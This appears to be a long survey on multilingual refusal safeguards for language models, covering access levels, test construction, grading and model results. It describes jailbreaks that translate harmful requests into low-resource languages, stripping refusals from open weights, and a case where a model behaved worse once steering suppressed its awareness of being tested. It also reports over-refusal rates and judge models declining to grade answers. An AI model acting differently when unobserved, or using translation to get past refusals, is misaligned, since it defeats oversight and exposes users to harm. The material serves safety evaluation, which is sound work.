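# Safeguards for closed-weight language models and safeguards that need model internals: keeping refusals consistent across languages

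## Closed models, open models and who can change what

The organisations that train large language models, their developers, also try to stop them from giving harmful help. Much of that work goes into refusal, in which a model declines a request or redirects it safely. The rest goes into safeguards around the model, such as standing instructions and separate filters. Some safeguards require access to the model's internals, while others need only the interface through which the developer sells it. A deployer, a company that builds a product on somebody else's model, often has only the interface, so the developer has already ruled out some of the safeguards the deployer could use.

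Language complicates the choice, because a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English may not do so in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training models. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 helped with under 1% of harmful requests in English, but with 79% when they tried each request in four low-resource languages.

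### How a model turns text into an answer

Software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer combines the list with information from other positions and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify each one by its token position and layer. A request of 20 tokens in a model with 40 layers therefore produces 800 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long.

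After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token it knows. If zₖ is the score of token k, the probability that k comes next is

p(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature, an adjustable setting. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. At a temperature close to zero the highest-scoring token wins almost every time. A higher temperature gives the others more of a chance, so the same request can meet a refusal on one run and get an answer on the next.

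The weights are the numbers inside the layers that determine how one set of activations becomes the next, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the model predicts pieces of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time to make the right piece more likely. The model learns to refuse in a later and much smaller round of training, which uses examples of good answers or people's preferences between answers. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations are new for every text. Retraining the weights therefore changes how the model behaves in every later conversation, whereas a change to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps making it while the model runs.

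A language model refuses a harmful request when the activations at the end of the request make the opening words of a refusal the most likely continuation, not because a line of code forbids the request. The same request in English and in Hausa starts as different tokens with different activations. The model refuses the Hausa version only if its layers bring those activations close enough to what it learned from its training examples, most of which are in English or a few other large languages.

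*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, selected from about 1,500, and concludes that refusals learned in English do not transfer reliably. It attributes this to uneven language coverage in pretraining and a shortage of preference data from native speakers. It also finds that a model's internal representation of what is unsafe transfers poorly between languages. Another cause is that developers rarely test for harms specific to a place. In one of the reviewed studies, a model responding in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English would be unlikely to include a question about those products.

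### Open and closed weights

Access to a model depends mostly on who has a copy of its weights, which are a set of files. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the files and lets others send requests to its own machines. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, run them and change them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models whose makers have published at least part of what others keep secret. "Closed" describes only outsiders' access, so OpenAI can still do anything to GPT-6 that someone with enough hardware can do to a downloaded Qwen model.

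*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data, the training configuration and the whole production pipeline as part of full access, along with the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights but little of the rest. They can inspect every activation the model produces in Hausa and still not know how much Hausa was in the training data.

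The same work defines access by what a party can obtain, regardless of its institutional role, and this definition is useful for deployers too. A company that rents an open-weight model through a hosting firm's interface may be able to do no more with it than with a closed model, unless it moves the model to its own machines.

Developers also decide when to withdraw their closed models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, so outsiders cannot repeat the 2023 experiment on that model after that date. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models. Downloaded weights remain usable for as long as someone keeps the files.

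### What a refusal looks like from outside

An assistant on a household-goods shop's website should refuse to tell a customer how to mix two cleaning products into a poisonous gas, but it should answer a customer who asks which products never to store together. Turning away the second customer would be over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. The two questions share most of their words, which makes them hard to tell apart in any language.

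Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, lists three forms in which a refusal can reach the deployer. A classifier that runs beside the model can stop the answer, in which case the response carries a marker that software can read. An input check can reject the request with an error code. Or the model can decline in ordinary text. Software can count markers and error codes, but recognising a refusal in ordinary text takes a human or machine judge that knows the language.

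A deployer should look for every form of refusal. An Anthropic billing guide for Claude Fable 5 describes the model's own refusals as also carrying the marker, which does not quite match the three-way list. Ordinary error monitoring will miss classifier refusals because Anthropic returns them as successful responses.

### One request through a product

Suppose the shop has built its assistant on a closed model and a customer writes in Swahili. Safeguards can act on the message at each of these points:

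1. The shop's software receives the message. It can translate the text into English, and it can ask a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe, whether to go on.
2. The software adds a system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model, and sends everything to the developer's interface. The prompt can tell the model what to decline.
3. The developer's own classifiers can turn the request down before the model writes a word. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* names the policy areas that trigger such a decision on recent Claude models, among them cyber harm, biological harm and a general category for other harms. Harmless work sometimes triggers them too.
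4. The model processes the text with weights that carry the developer's refusal training. As the layers run, the developer can also read the activations with a probe, a small classifier that flags harmful exchanges, or alter them to push the model towards refusing.
5. The answer comes out token by token, and the developer's classifiers can cut it off in the middle. Anthropic tells deployers to treat the fragment as incomplete and discard it.
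6. If the deployer has asked for it, a request that the classifiers turned down can go to another model. The response names the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of that conversation may go straight to the substitute, which could mislead a tester who thinks the original model is still replying.
7. The shop's software receives the answer, can run a guard model over it, and translates it back into Swahili if it translated the question.
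8. The developer can act after the exchange is over. Since October 2026, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record, companies that resell or build on Claude can identify their individual customers to Anthropic, so that a ban can fall on one customer and spare the rest. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour by the model itself, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

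The shop controls what happens before the message leaves its software and after the answer comes back. In between, it chooses the instructions and perhaps the substitute model. If it had run an open-weight model on its own servers, it could have acted at every point on the list. But it would also have had to supply every safeguard that the developer's classifiers provide for a closed model, because the only safeguard in the downloaded weights is refusal training.

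### Levels of access

Writers on auditing usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. They agree fairly well that black-box access means sending text and reading the reply, and that white-box access means being able to inspect the model's internals, but they define grey-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses the term for a company that deploys another firm's model and has the prompts and logs but no internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use it for access to token probabilities, fine-tuning on custom data and even some activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box". A developer who reports that auditors had grey-box access could therefore mean that they read server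 logs or that they fine-tuned the model. The finer scale below has six levels, from the least access to the most.

The first kind of access, which everybody has, is sending text to the model and reading the text it returns. This is enough to translate messages, run a guard model and do most testing. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible requests, and each additional language multiplies that space.

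The interface lets deployers write a system prompt, which Anthropic accepts through a dedicated parameter of each request. Deployers are losing some control over sampling. OpenAI instructs them to remove temperature, a related setting named top_p and token log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities in the formula above) from any GPT-6 request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so deployers can never use these settings with them. Deployers can use the settings with GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna if they switch reasoning off.

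Anthropic has also reduced what deployers can control. It returns an error for any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and warns in its release notes that the setting can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which it launched in October 2026. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* rules out prefilling on Claude Fable 5.1, in which the deployer writes the first words of the model's answer, and recommends instructions in the system prompt instead.

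These restrictions make refusals harder to measure, because a tester without log-probabilities has to repeat a request many times and count the refusals. Log-probabilities would show how close the model came to answering a request it refused. Charnock and colleagues also explain that a developer who returns log-probabilities risks letting outsiders work out details of the model's size and architecture.

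The third level is customer fine-tuning. A deployer sends in training examples, and the provider uses them to adjust a copy of the weights, which stays on the provider's machines. The deployer can therefore change the weights within the provider's limits but never holds them. OpenAI is winding this service down. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, narrowed access again in July to those that had recently used a fine-tuned model, and will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for its strongest public model, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through the Claude interface either, though it invites interested customers to ask. Amazon still sells it for some of its own models, including Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS's *Customize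 a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. A deployer that plans to teach a closed model better refusals in Swahili should therefore check that fine-tuning is available before collecting examples.

The fourth level of access is reading activations, which the deployer of a closed model cannot do. For example, none of the endpoints that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra returns activations. A probe needs only this level of access because it doesn't change the model's computation.

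At the fifth level, a person can change activations as well as read them. Activation steering, for example, adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Yang and colleagues compute this vector by taking the model's average activation when it refuses and subtracting its average activation when it doesn't. Steering doesn't change the weights, so removing the vector restores the original model.

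The last level is changing the weights. Anyone who can do this can train a model to refuse requests or to stop refusing them. Developers of closed models protect their refusals partly by keeping the weights private. Developers of open-weight models don't have this protection, so anyone with a copy can choose whether to keep the refusals or remove them.

A developer could offer some of the deeper levels of access without releasing the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders work with activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and they think the security risks are manageable. But their argument concerns a few vetted evaluators under contract, and it would be much harder to make for thousands of paying customers.

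### Which safeguard needs which access

| Safeguard | Access needed | Deployer using a closed model | Developer of that model | Anyone running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Interface settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Text in and out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guard model | Text in and out | Yes, around the model | Yes, and can make it compulsory | Yes, but has to supply it |
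| Customer fine-tuning | A training service from the provider | Only where the provider sells it | No need: can train the weights directly | No need: can train the weights directly |
| Refusal training | Changing weights | No, except in part through customer fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, with hardware and examples |
| Activation steering | Changing activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation probe | Reading activations | No | Yes | Yes |

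Most research on low-resource languages falls in the lower half of the table. Lemofouet and colleagues sort the methods they reviewed into better data, new training objectives and direct changes to a model's internals, and nearly all of these methods train or edit weights. A deployer of a closed model can mainly use the work that produces a separate guard model. The experiments on internals use open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 because outside researchers can access their internals. Only the developer of a large closed model can find out whether a method would work as well on it.

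The table has no column for outside evaluators, who test a closed model by agreement with its developer and can get more access than a customer. Charnock and colleagues list the kinds of access they could be given, some of which would be valuable for multilingual work even without access to the internals. An evaluator who can switch off the developer's classifiers can tell whether a Zulu request failed because the model refused it or because a filter caught it. One who can query a version without refusal training can tell whether the model is able to give harmful help in Zulu at all. This matters because a lack of ability can look much like a safeguard until the next version of the model gains that ability.

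Evaluators can also ask developers for information about training data. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers who disclose a substantial amount report how common hazardous topics are in each language's training data, and that those who disclose the most report each language's share of the data. Either figure would help an evaluator decide which languages to test first. Time also limits testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which leaves little time to test a dozen languages with people who can read the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside evaluators' access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often just the text interface that customers use.

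## Building a refusal test in several languages

A tester measures refusals by sending harmful and harmless requests in each language and reading what comes back. Most of the work goes into making the result for Swahili comparable with the result for English. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the languages and the kinds of harm.
2. Collect harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble them.
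3. Put both sets into every language and check the translations.
4. Send each request several times and keep every answer.
5. Grade the answers.
6. Report for each language how often the model helped with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

### Languages and harms

Researchers usually sort languages by how much web text exists in them. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail, an early multilingual refusal test, and sorted languages by their share of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. A language with more than 1% of the archive counts as high-resource, one with less than 0.1% as low-resource, and the rest as medium-resource. They chose three languages from each group and added English, so that testers can see whether refusals weaken as text gets scarcer.

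The archive is only a rough guide to what a particular model learned from. Chinese counts as high-resource by this measure but makes up only 0.13% of the pretraining data of Meta's LLaMA-2 (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023, *All Languages Matter*). For their test, XSafety, Wang, Tu and colleagues picked ten of the world's most widely used languages, because a failure in one of them can hurt more people. M-ALERT (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs Lost in Translation*) covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, which have good translation systems and good judges. Its measurements are therefore clean, but they cover only languages where refusals are likely to be strong already. A deployer should start with the languages its customers write in and add a few low-resource ones, since an attacker can use any language the model understands.

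The mix of harms in a test also affects the result. M-ALERT sorts its requests into 32 categories, and most models do well on hate speech and badly on cannabis and propaganda. Leaving out those last two raises the models' overall safety scores by around 2%. Cannabis is legal in some countries, so a low score in that category may not be a failure. Testers should therefore report each category separately. Two newer tests start from local rules instead of a general list. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its categories from 17 regional regulatory sources, and *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 categories specific to each country, drawn from its institutions, online platforms and laws.

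### Harmless requests

A refusal test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything in Thai would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The best harmless requests look like the harmful ones, such as a shop customer asking which cleaning products never to store together. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), an English and Korean test about national security and public safety, pairs every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic or with similar keywords. If a model refuses both, it is probably reacting to the words and ignoring the purpose.

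*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MORBench, the main multilingual test of over-refusal. It has 8,400 harmless requests that sound toxic, 100 for each combination of seven languages and twelve categories. For example, Llama 2 7B refused a request for a humorous picture of a well-known politician that respects the politician's rights.

To build the test, Pan and colleagues had an open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, write toxic requests in each language and then rewrite each one as several harmless requests. A moderation step removed any that were still harmful. They then found some rewritten requests that several models refused, and measured how the activations for these differed from those for the toxic originals. They kept the candidates whose activations differed from those of their own originals in the way most similar to this. Building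 the test therefore required models with readable activations, but anyone can send the finished requests to a closed model.

MORBench has weaknesses for comparing languages. Mixtral wrote the requests separately in each language, so the Japanese set may be harder than the French one. The selection also favours requests that models tend to refuse, so the scores will overstate how often ordinary customers are refused. None of its seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese) is low-resource. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap, with borderline harmless requests in twelve languages, including Bengali and Malay. Its published "oversensitivity rate" averages refusals with mistakes on multiple-choice questions about what is harmful, so a tester interested in refusals should use only the refusal part.

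### Translated, adapted and native requests

| Test | Built by | Languages | Size | Source of the non-English requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Deng and colleagues | 10 | 315 requests in each | Native speakers translated English requests |
| XSafety | Wang and colleagues | 10 | 2,800 requests in each | Machine translation, corrected by professional translators |
| M-ALERT | Friedrich and colleagues | 5 | About 15,000 requests in each | The best of several machine translations |
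| LinguaSafe | Ning and colleagues | 12 | 45,000 entries in total | A mix of translated, culturally adapted and native text |
| ROK-FORTRESS | Lee and colleagues | 2 | 1,235 tasks, each in two or four versions | Native speakers translated and adapted English requests |

Machine translation is the cheapest way to get a large test, and it works well between widely spoken European languages. Friedrich and colleagues ran each request through three translation systems, used a program to estimate the quality of each translation, and kept the best one. They discarded only 0.2% of the requests, and human reviewers gave a sample of the translations an average score of 0.95 out of 1.

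The same approach can fail badly in smaller languages. When a language model translated without further help, Ning and colleagues found errors in 71% of the Bengali samples and 36% of the Malay samples they checked. They then had a model score each translation against instructions such as preserving the harmful intent and rewrite the weak ones, and people reviewed the results. Errors fell to 12% in Bengali and 3% in Malay.

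Such errors often make a model look safer than it is. If the translation garbles a request for a weapon, the model cannot help with it, and the answer counts as safe. Professional proofreading reduces the problem at modest cost. For XSafety, proofreaders changed 15.5% of the machine translations in a first round and 3.4% in a second, for $3,000 in all. Native speakers translated MultiJail, and Deng and colleagues aimed for a pass rate above 97% when a separate group checked a sample, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, still found severe mistranslations in it.

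A good translation keeps the request the same in every language, which makes the results comparable, but the test still reflects the harms of the culture the request came from. Because XSafety draws mostly on a Chinese collection, it removed requests tied to China and had translators change wording that would not express the same harm elsewhere. This made the test more general but did not add harms particular to Bengal or Russia.

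Requests written by native speakers can cover local harms. For the Aya red-teaming dataset, people wrote harmful requests directly in eight languages and labelled each one as global or local. Ning and colleagues collected native text from forums and social media, partly because earlier research had found it more toxic than translated text. But native requests usually have no English equivalent. If a model fails more often on native Hungarian requests than on English ones, the cause could be the language or simply harder requests. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to LinguaSafe. Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety tests for African languages than for other multilingual regions, so a tester working in Hausa may have to commission requests.

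Cultural adaptation, or transcreation, lies between translation and native authorship. The adapter keeps the intent of a request and replaces its places, institutions and people with local equivalents. ROK-FORTRESS uses this to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the setting. Each of its 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions has four versions, which combine English or Korean with an American or Korean setting. A question about Groom Lake, an American test site, becomes one about the Anheung Test Site. The other 565 tasks have no local references and need only an English and a Korean version.

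This design showed that the language mattered more than the setting. Across 14 models, switching to Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points out of 100, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. But the requests may explain much of the 10-point drop. Red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had refined them against American models, using role-play and other disguises that may not work in translation. When Lee and colleagues cut each request down to a plain sentence or two, the average difference between English and Korean shrank to about 0.9 points, though they scored this run by whether the model complied, not by how harmful its answer was. A comparison of languages should therefore begin with plain requests. Testers who also want to try disguised attacks should have people write new ones in each language.

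For most purposes, a matched set is the better core because it allows direct comparison with English. Testers can add a smaller native set to check for local harms, as long as they report its results separately.

### Sampling several answers

Deng and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that answers would not vary from run to run. However, this setting shows only the model's most likely behaviour, and several current closed models no longer accept it. The alternative is to send each prompt repeatedly.

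Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to every request. They chose that number by simulating models whose safety depended on a single underlying trait and checking how much of the variation in the results the trait explained. It explained 24% with one answer per request, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. In their real data, low-resource languages had more requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so a single answer is least reliable in the languages that most need testing.

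If a model gives harmful help with a certain request one time in ten, a single try has a 10% chance of revealing this, and ten tries have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A report should give both the share of all answers that are harmful, which estimates the risk on one attempt, and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, which matters for an attacker who keeps trying. The second figure rises with the number of tries, so the report should also state that number.

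### Grading the answers

Graders need a rule for mixed answers. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) compares English and Somali refusals in four open-weight models. It counts a warning followed by usable instructions as help, and a refusal that suggests harmless alternatives as a refusal. ROK-FORTRESS replaces a single verdict with up to seven yes-or-no questions written for each request, such as whether the answer explains how to obtain a restricted material.

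A judge can read answers in the original language or in an English back-translation. Deng and colleagues ran the answers through Google Translate and had GPT-4 grade the English. They argue that telling safe from unsafe answers doesn't require a high-quality translation, which is plausible for a flat refusal or a list of instructions but less so for slang or hints. In a trial run, GPT-4 agreed well with human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the human graders had read the same translations, so this result is evidence that GPT-4 could grade English text and provides little information about what the translation had lost.

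A more capable model isn't always a better judge. For XSafety, ChatGPT graded back-translated answers, and human annotators agreed with it in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. The researchers then examined 100 answers on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed. ChatGPT was right about 76 of them, and in 70 of those cases GPT-4 had marked a safe answer as unsafe.

Native speakers need to check judges that read the original language, but researchers rarely have enough native speakers. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of two human graders on 300 answers in ten languages. In 93% to 97% of cases, the model and the graders agreed on whether the answer was safe. Native speakers assessed the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, but the check on Swahili and Javanese relied on Google Translate. Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 74 answers they both graded.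 As Dahir acknowledges, this evidence is weaker than it sounds because the judge's verdicts were visible during the check and only six of the answers gave harmful help. A stronger check would hide the verdicts and include more answers that are hard to grade.

A judge's accuracy can also change between languages. Lee and colleagues compared panels of three judge models by their F1 score, which reaches 1 when a panel finds every harmful answer and raises no false alarms. The panel that did best on the original English requests scored 0.88 there but only 0.75 on the fully adapted Korean ones. They used a single panel throughout, which scored at least 0.78 on every version. Choosing the best panel for each language would have mixed differences between judges into the comparison between languages.

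Even a small difference in the judge's accuracy between languages can create a false gap in the results. Suppose that 3% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Thai, and that the judge catches 90% of them in each language. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the safe answers in English and 6% in Thai, it will report rates of about 3.7% and 8.5%. The model would appear more than twice as unsafe in Thai, although it is equally safe in both languages. Native speakers can catch this error by grading one random sample of answers the judge labelled safe and another of answers it labelled unsafe.

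Some judge models also refuse to grade certain answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to grade 34 of Dahir's 800 answers, which Dahir then graded by hand. Claude Opus 4.5, otherwise the most accurate single judge in the Korean study, graded only 77% of that study's material. Dropping the ungraded answers could distort the result, because they are unlikely to be a random sample.

### Refusal or incomprehension

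A crude test would count a model's failure to understand Somali as safety. To avoid this, Dahir adds a third label, "unclear", for answers that are incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 harmful requests in English. Of 100 in Somali, it refused 7, helped with 12 and gave unclear answers to 81. Counting the unclear answers as safe would give a safety rate of 88%, while counting only refusals would give 7%.

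To help explain the unclear answers, Dahir sent the models 50 ordinary requests in Somali. Llama gave helpful answers to only 2% of them, so the fact that it rarely helped with harmful requests is weak evidence about its safeguards. Gemma 2 9B gave helpful answers to 32% of the ordinary requests and refused 60 of the harmful ones, so more of its safety in Somali seems to come from real refusals. Aya 23 8B failed in another way, refusing 34% of the ordinary requests.

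Incomprehension is a smaller problem in larger models. Zhang and colleagues used a second model to check for it in the answers of xAI's Grok models, the only family in their study that showed signs of it. They found it in 2.2% of the answers, and correcting for it changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. It is still worth checking for in each new language, and testers can use the harmless requests already in the test to do so.

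### Three rates for each language

Once every answer has a label, the tester can calculate the results. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model helps with:

unsafe-response rate = harmful requests the model helped with / all harmful requests

The over-refusal rate does the same for harmless requests:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests the model refused / all harmless requests

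Unclear answers stay in the denominator of both, and the report should list them separately. Neither rate shows whether the model fails on the same requests in each language. For that, the tester needs a matched set and a third rate:

unsafe rate among requests answered safely in English = requests safe in English but unsafe in the target language / requests safe in English

If a model answers 90 of 100 harmful requests safely in English, and 27 of those 90 get an unsafe answer in the target language, the third rate is 27 / 90 = 30%. This is the share of the safe results a deployer saw in English that would fail in the target language.

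Suppose also that 6 of the 10 requests that got unsafe responses in English get them in the target language too. The overall unsafe-response rate is then 33% in the target language, against 10% in English. Of these requests, 27 get unsafe responses only in the target language and 4 only in English. McNemar's test, which Dahir uses for refusals, uses only these 31 requests. If language made no difference, they should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 4 would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

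Random variation can inflate the third rate, because a request that got a safe response in English on one run might get an unsafe one on the next. Running the English test twice and calculating the same rate from the first run to the second gives a baseline for this variation. If 5% of the requests that got safe responses in the first run get unsafe ones in the second, only the excess over 5% in another language can be due to the language.

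A model can have similar safety rates in several languages and still fail on different requests in each. In M-ALERT, QwQ-32B answered between 97% and 98% of requests safely in each of the five languages, but only 89% of requests got the same verdict in all five. The failures in the five languages add up to about 11% of the requests, so very few requests can have failed in more than one language. Some of this may be chance, since Friedrich and colleagues sampled the models' answers randomly. Still, fixing the requests that failed in English would have prevented few of the failures in Italian.

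### What zero failures can show

A model can refuse all 300 harmful requests in a test and still have a failure rate of about 1%. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials in each language, all without a failure.

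Ten answers to each of 30 requests make 300 answers but not 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Small tests leave the true refusal rate uncertain. For a test of 100 requests with no failures, Dahir gives a range of 96% to 100%. ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate of 0.63% on the English part of MultiJail came from 2 requests out of 315, and one more failure would have raised it by half.

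### What each level of access adds

A tester with interface access can calculate all the rates above. For each request, the tester should record the answer, any marker or error code showing that a classifier blocked it, and the name of the model that replied. Blocks and written refusals both protect the user, but they can fail in different languages. If the tester adds them together, a classifier that works in Zulu could hide the fact that the model rarely refuses in that language.

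Where the interface also exposes token probabilities, the tester can use them to score each request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, use a refusal score taken from the first token of the answer:

refusal score = log(Σ p(t) over refusal tokens) − log(Σ p(t) over all other tokens)

Here p(t) is the probability that the answer begins with token t. Refusal tokens are tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" in English. If their combined probability is 80%, the score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. At 50% the score is zero, and at 2% it is about −3.9. Two requests that the model refuses can therefore have very different scores.

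The list of refusal tokens has to be made separately for each language. The researchers sent the model harmful and harmless requests, then picked first tokens that were both common in its answers to the harmful ones and distinctive of those answers. They used the score while preparing PolyRefuse, their set of requests in 14 languages. The score is a shortcut and can misjudge an answer, since "I" can open a refusal or a helpful answer, and a model can apologise and then help. A tester should check the score against graded answers in each language before relying on it.

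A tester who can read a model's activations can check whether it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones before it writes anything. The same researchers measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be the average distance from its activations to those of other requests of the same kind, and b the average distance to those of the opposite kind. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all requests. It approaches 1 when the two kinds form tight, separate groups and falls to around 0 when they overlap.

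For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. The lower scores outside English are consistent with the model separating harmful from harmless requests less clearly in those languages. But Yoruba scored higher than German, and the model still helped with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Separation in the activations can help explain a failure, but testers still need to read the answers.

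### Is interface access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) summarises their case that auditors also need white-box and "outside-the-box" access, which would allow stronger attacks and more informative tests. Che and colleagues treat black-box results as a lower bound on how badly a model can fail. An auditor who finds failures through the interface knows that the worst case is at least that bad, but finding none is much less informative. Che and colleagues also attack models by tampering with activations and weights, and find that this exposes failures more reliably.

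One example that supports this view is Anthropic's testing of Claude 4.5, which Mishra and colleagues also describe. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When Anthropic steered its activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, and one steering vector produced misaligned behaviour in 8% of cases. Testers without access to the model's internals could not have run that experiment. They would also have trouble telling whether a model refuses in Swahili because it recognises the harm or because the request looks like a test.

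Mishra and colleagues reply that a failure produced by steering does not show that any user could cause it. Their proof starts from the fact that a model has a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts can be listed. Each prompt leads to one point in the space of activations, and no prompt reaches the gaps between those points. Adding a steering vector almost surely moves the activations into a gap. They also searched three open-weight models for prompts that reproduce the steered activations and found none. On this view, auditors should report attacks on the internals separately from attacks through prompts, particularly for closed models.

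The proof does not fully support the reply, because it rules out only a prompt that reproduces the steered activations exactly, and quite different activations can also lead to a harmful answer. For example, translating a request into Yoruba and steering the model can both get past a refusal without producing the same internal state. A failure under steering is therefore a reason to look for a prompt with the same effect, and an auditor who cannot find one should say how hard they looked.

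Another reply is that a deployer wants to know how the whole product behaves, including the developer's classifiers, and only tests through the interface measure that. An auditor who examines the model alone could report failures that a classifier would have stopped. But even thousands of tests without a failure cannot show that no harmful request in Swahili could get through. Access to the internals gives the auditor more ways to search for such a request, but it cannot prove that none exists.

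## What tests of closed models show, language by language

Published tests give conflicting answers about which closed models refuse reliably in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues sent the MultiJail requests to 16 models in ten languages, and some models gave harmful help most often in English. In a later test in 79 languages, translation alone was enough to get models to answer many requests they had refused in English.

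### Unsafe answers by model family

The Stanford researchers tested 16 models, most of them at four combinations of temperature and top_p, for a total of 61 "configurations". They collected ten answers to each request, 1.9 million in all. Most of the models are small, cheap versions from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the strongest that developers sell today.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate | Safest model | Least safe model | Configurations least safe in English |
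|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | deepseek-chat | deepseek-chat | 4 |

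The researchers describe all five families as closed, although DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

Each rate in the table averages over all ten languages. Changing the sampling settings moved a model's rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, far less than changing the model did. Newer models were not always safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude 3 Haiku, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

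A low rate can also come from excessive caution. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals using the writer's credit card online. A model that refuses to answer it still counts as safe. The study did not measure over-refusal, so its figures do not show whether DeepSeek's 3% comes from good judgement or from refusing too often.

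### Separating the model, the request and the language

An unsafe answer in Swahili could be due to a weak model, a hard request, the language in general, or something about that particular request in Swahili. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their formula gives the probability that model j answers request i safely in language L:

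P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

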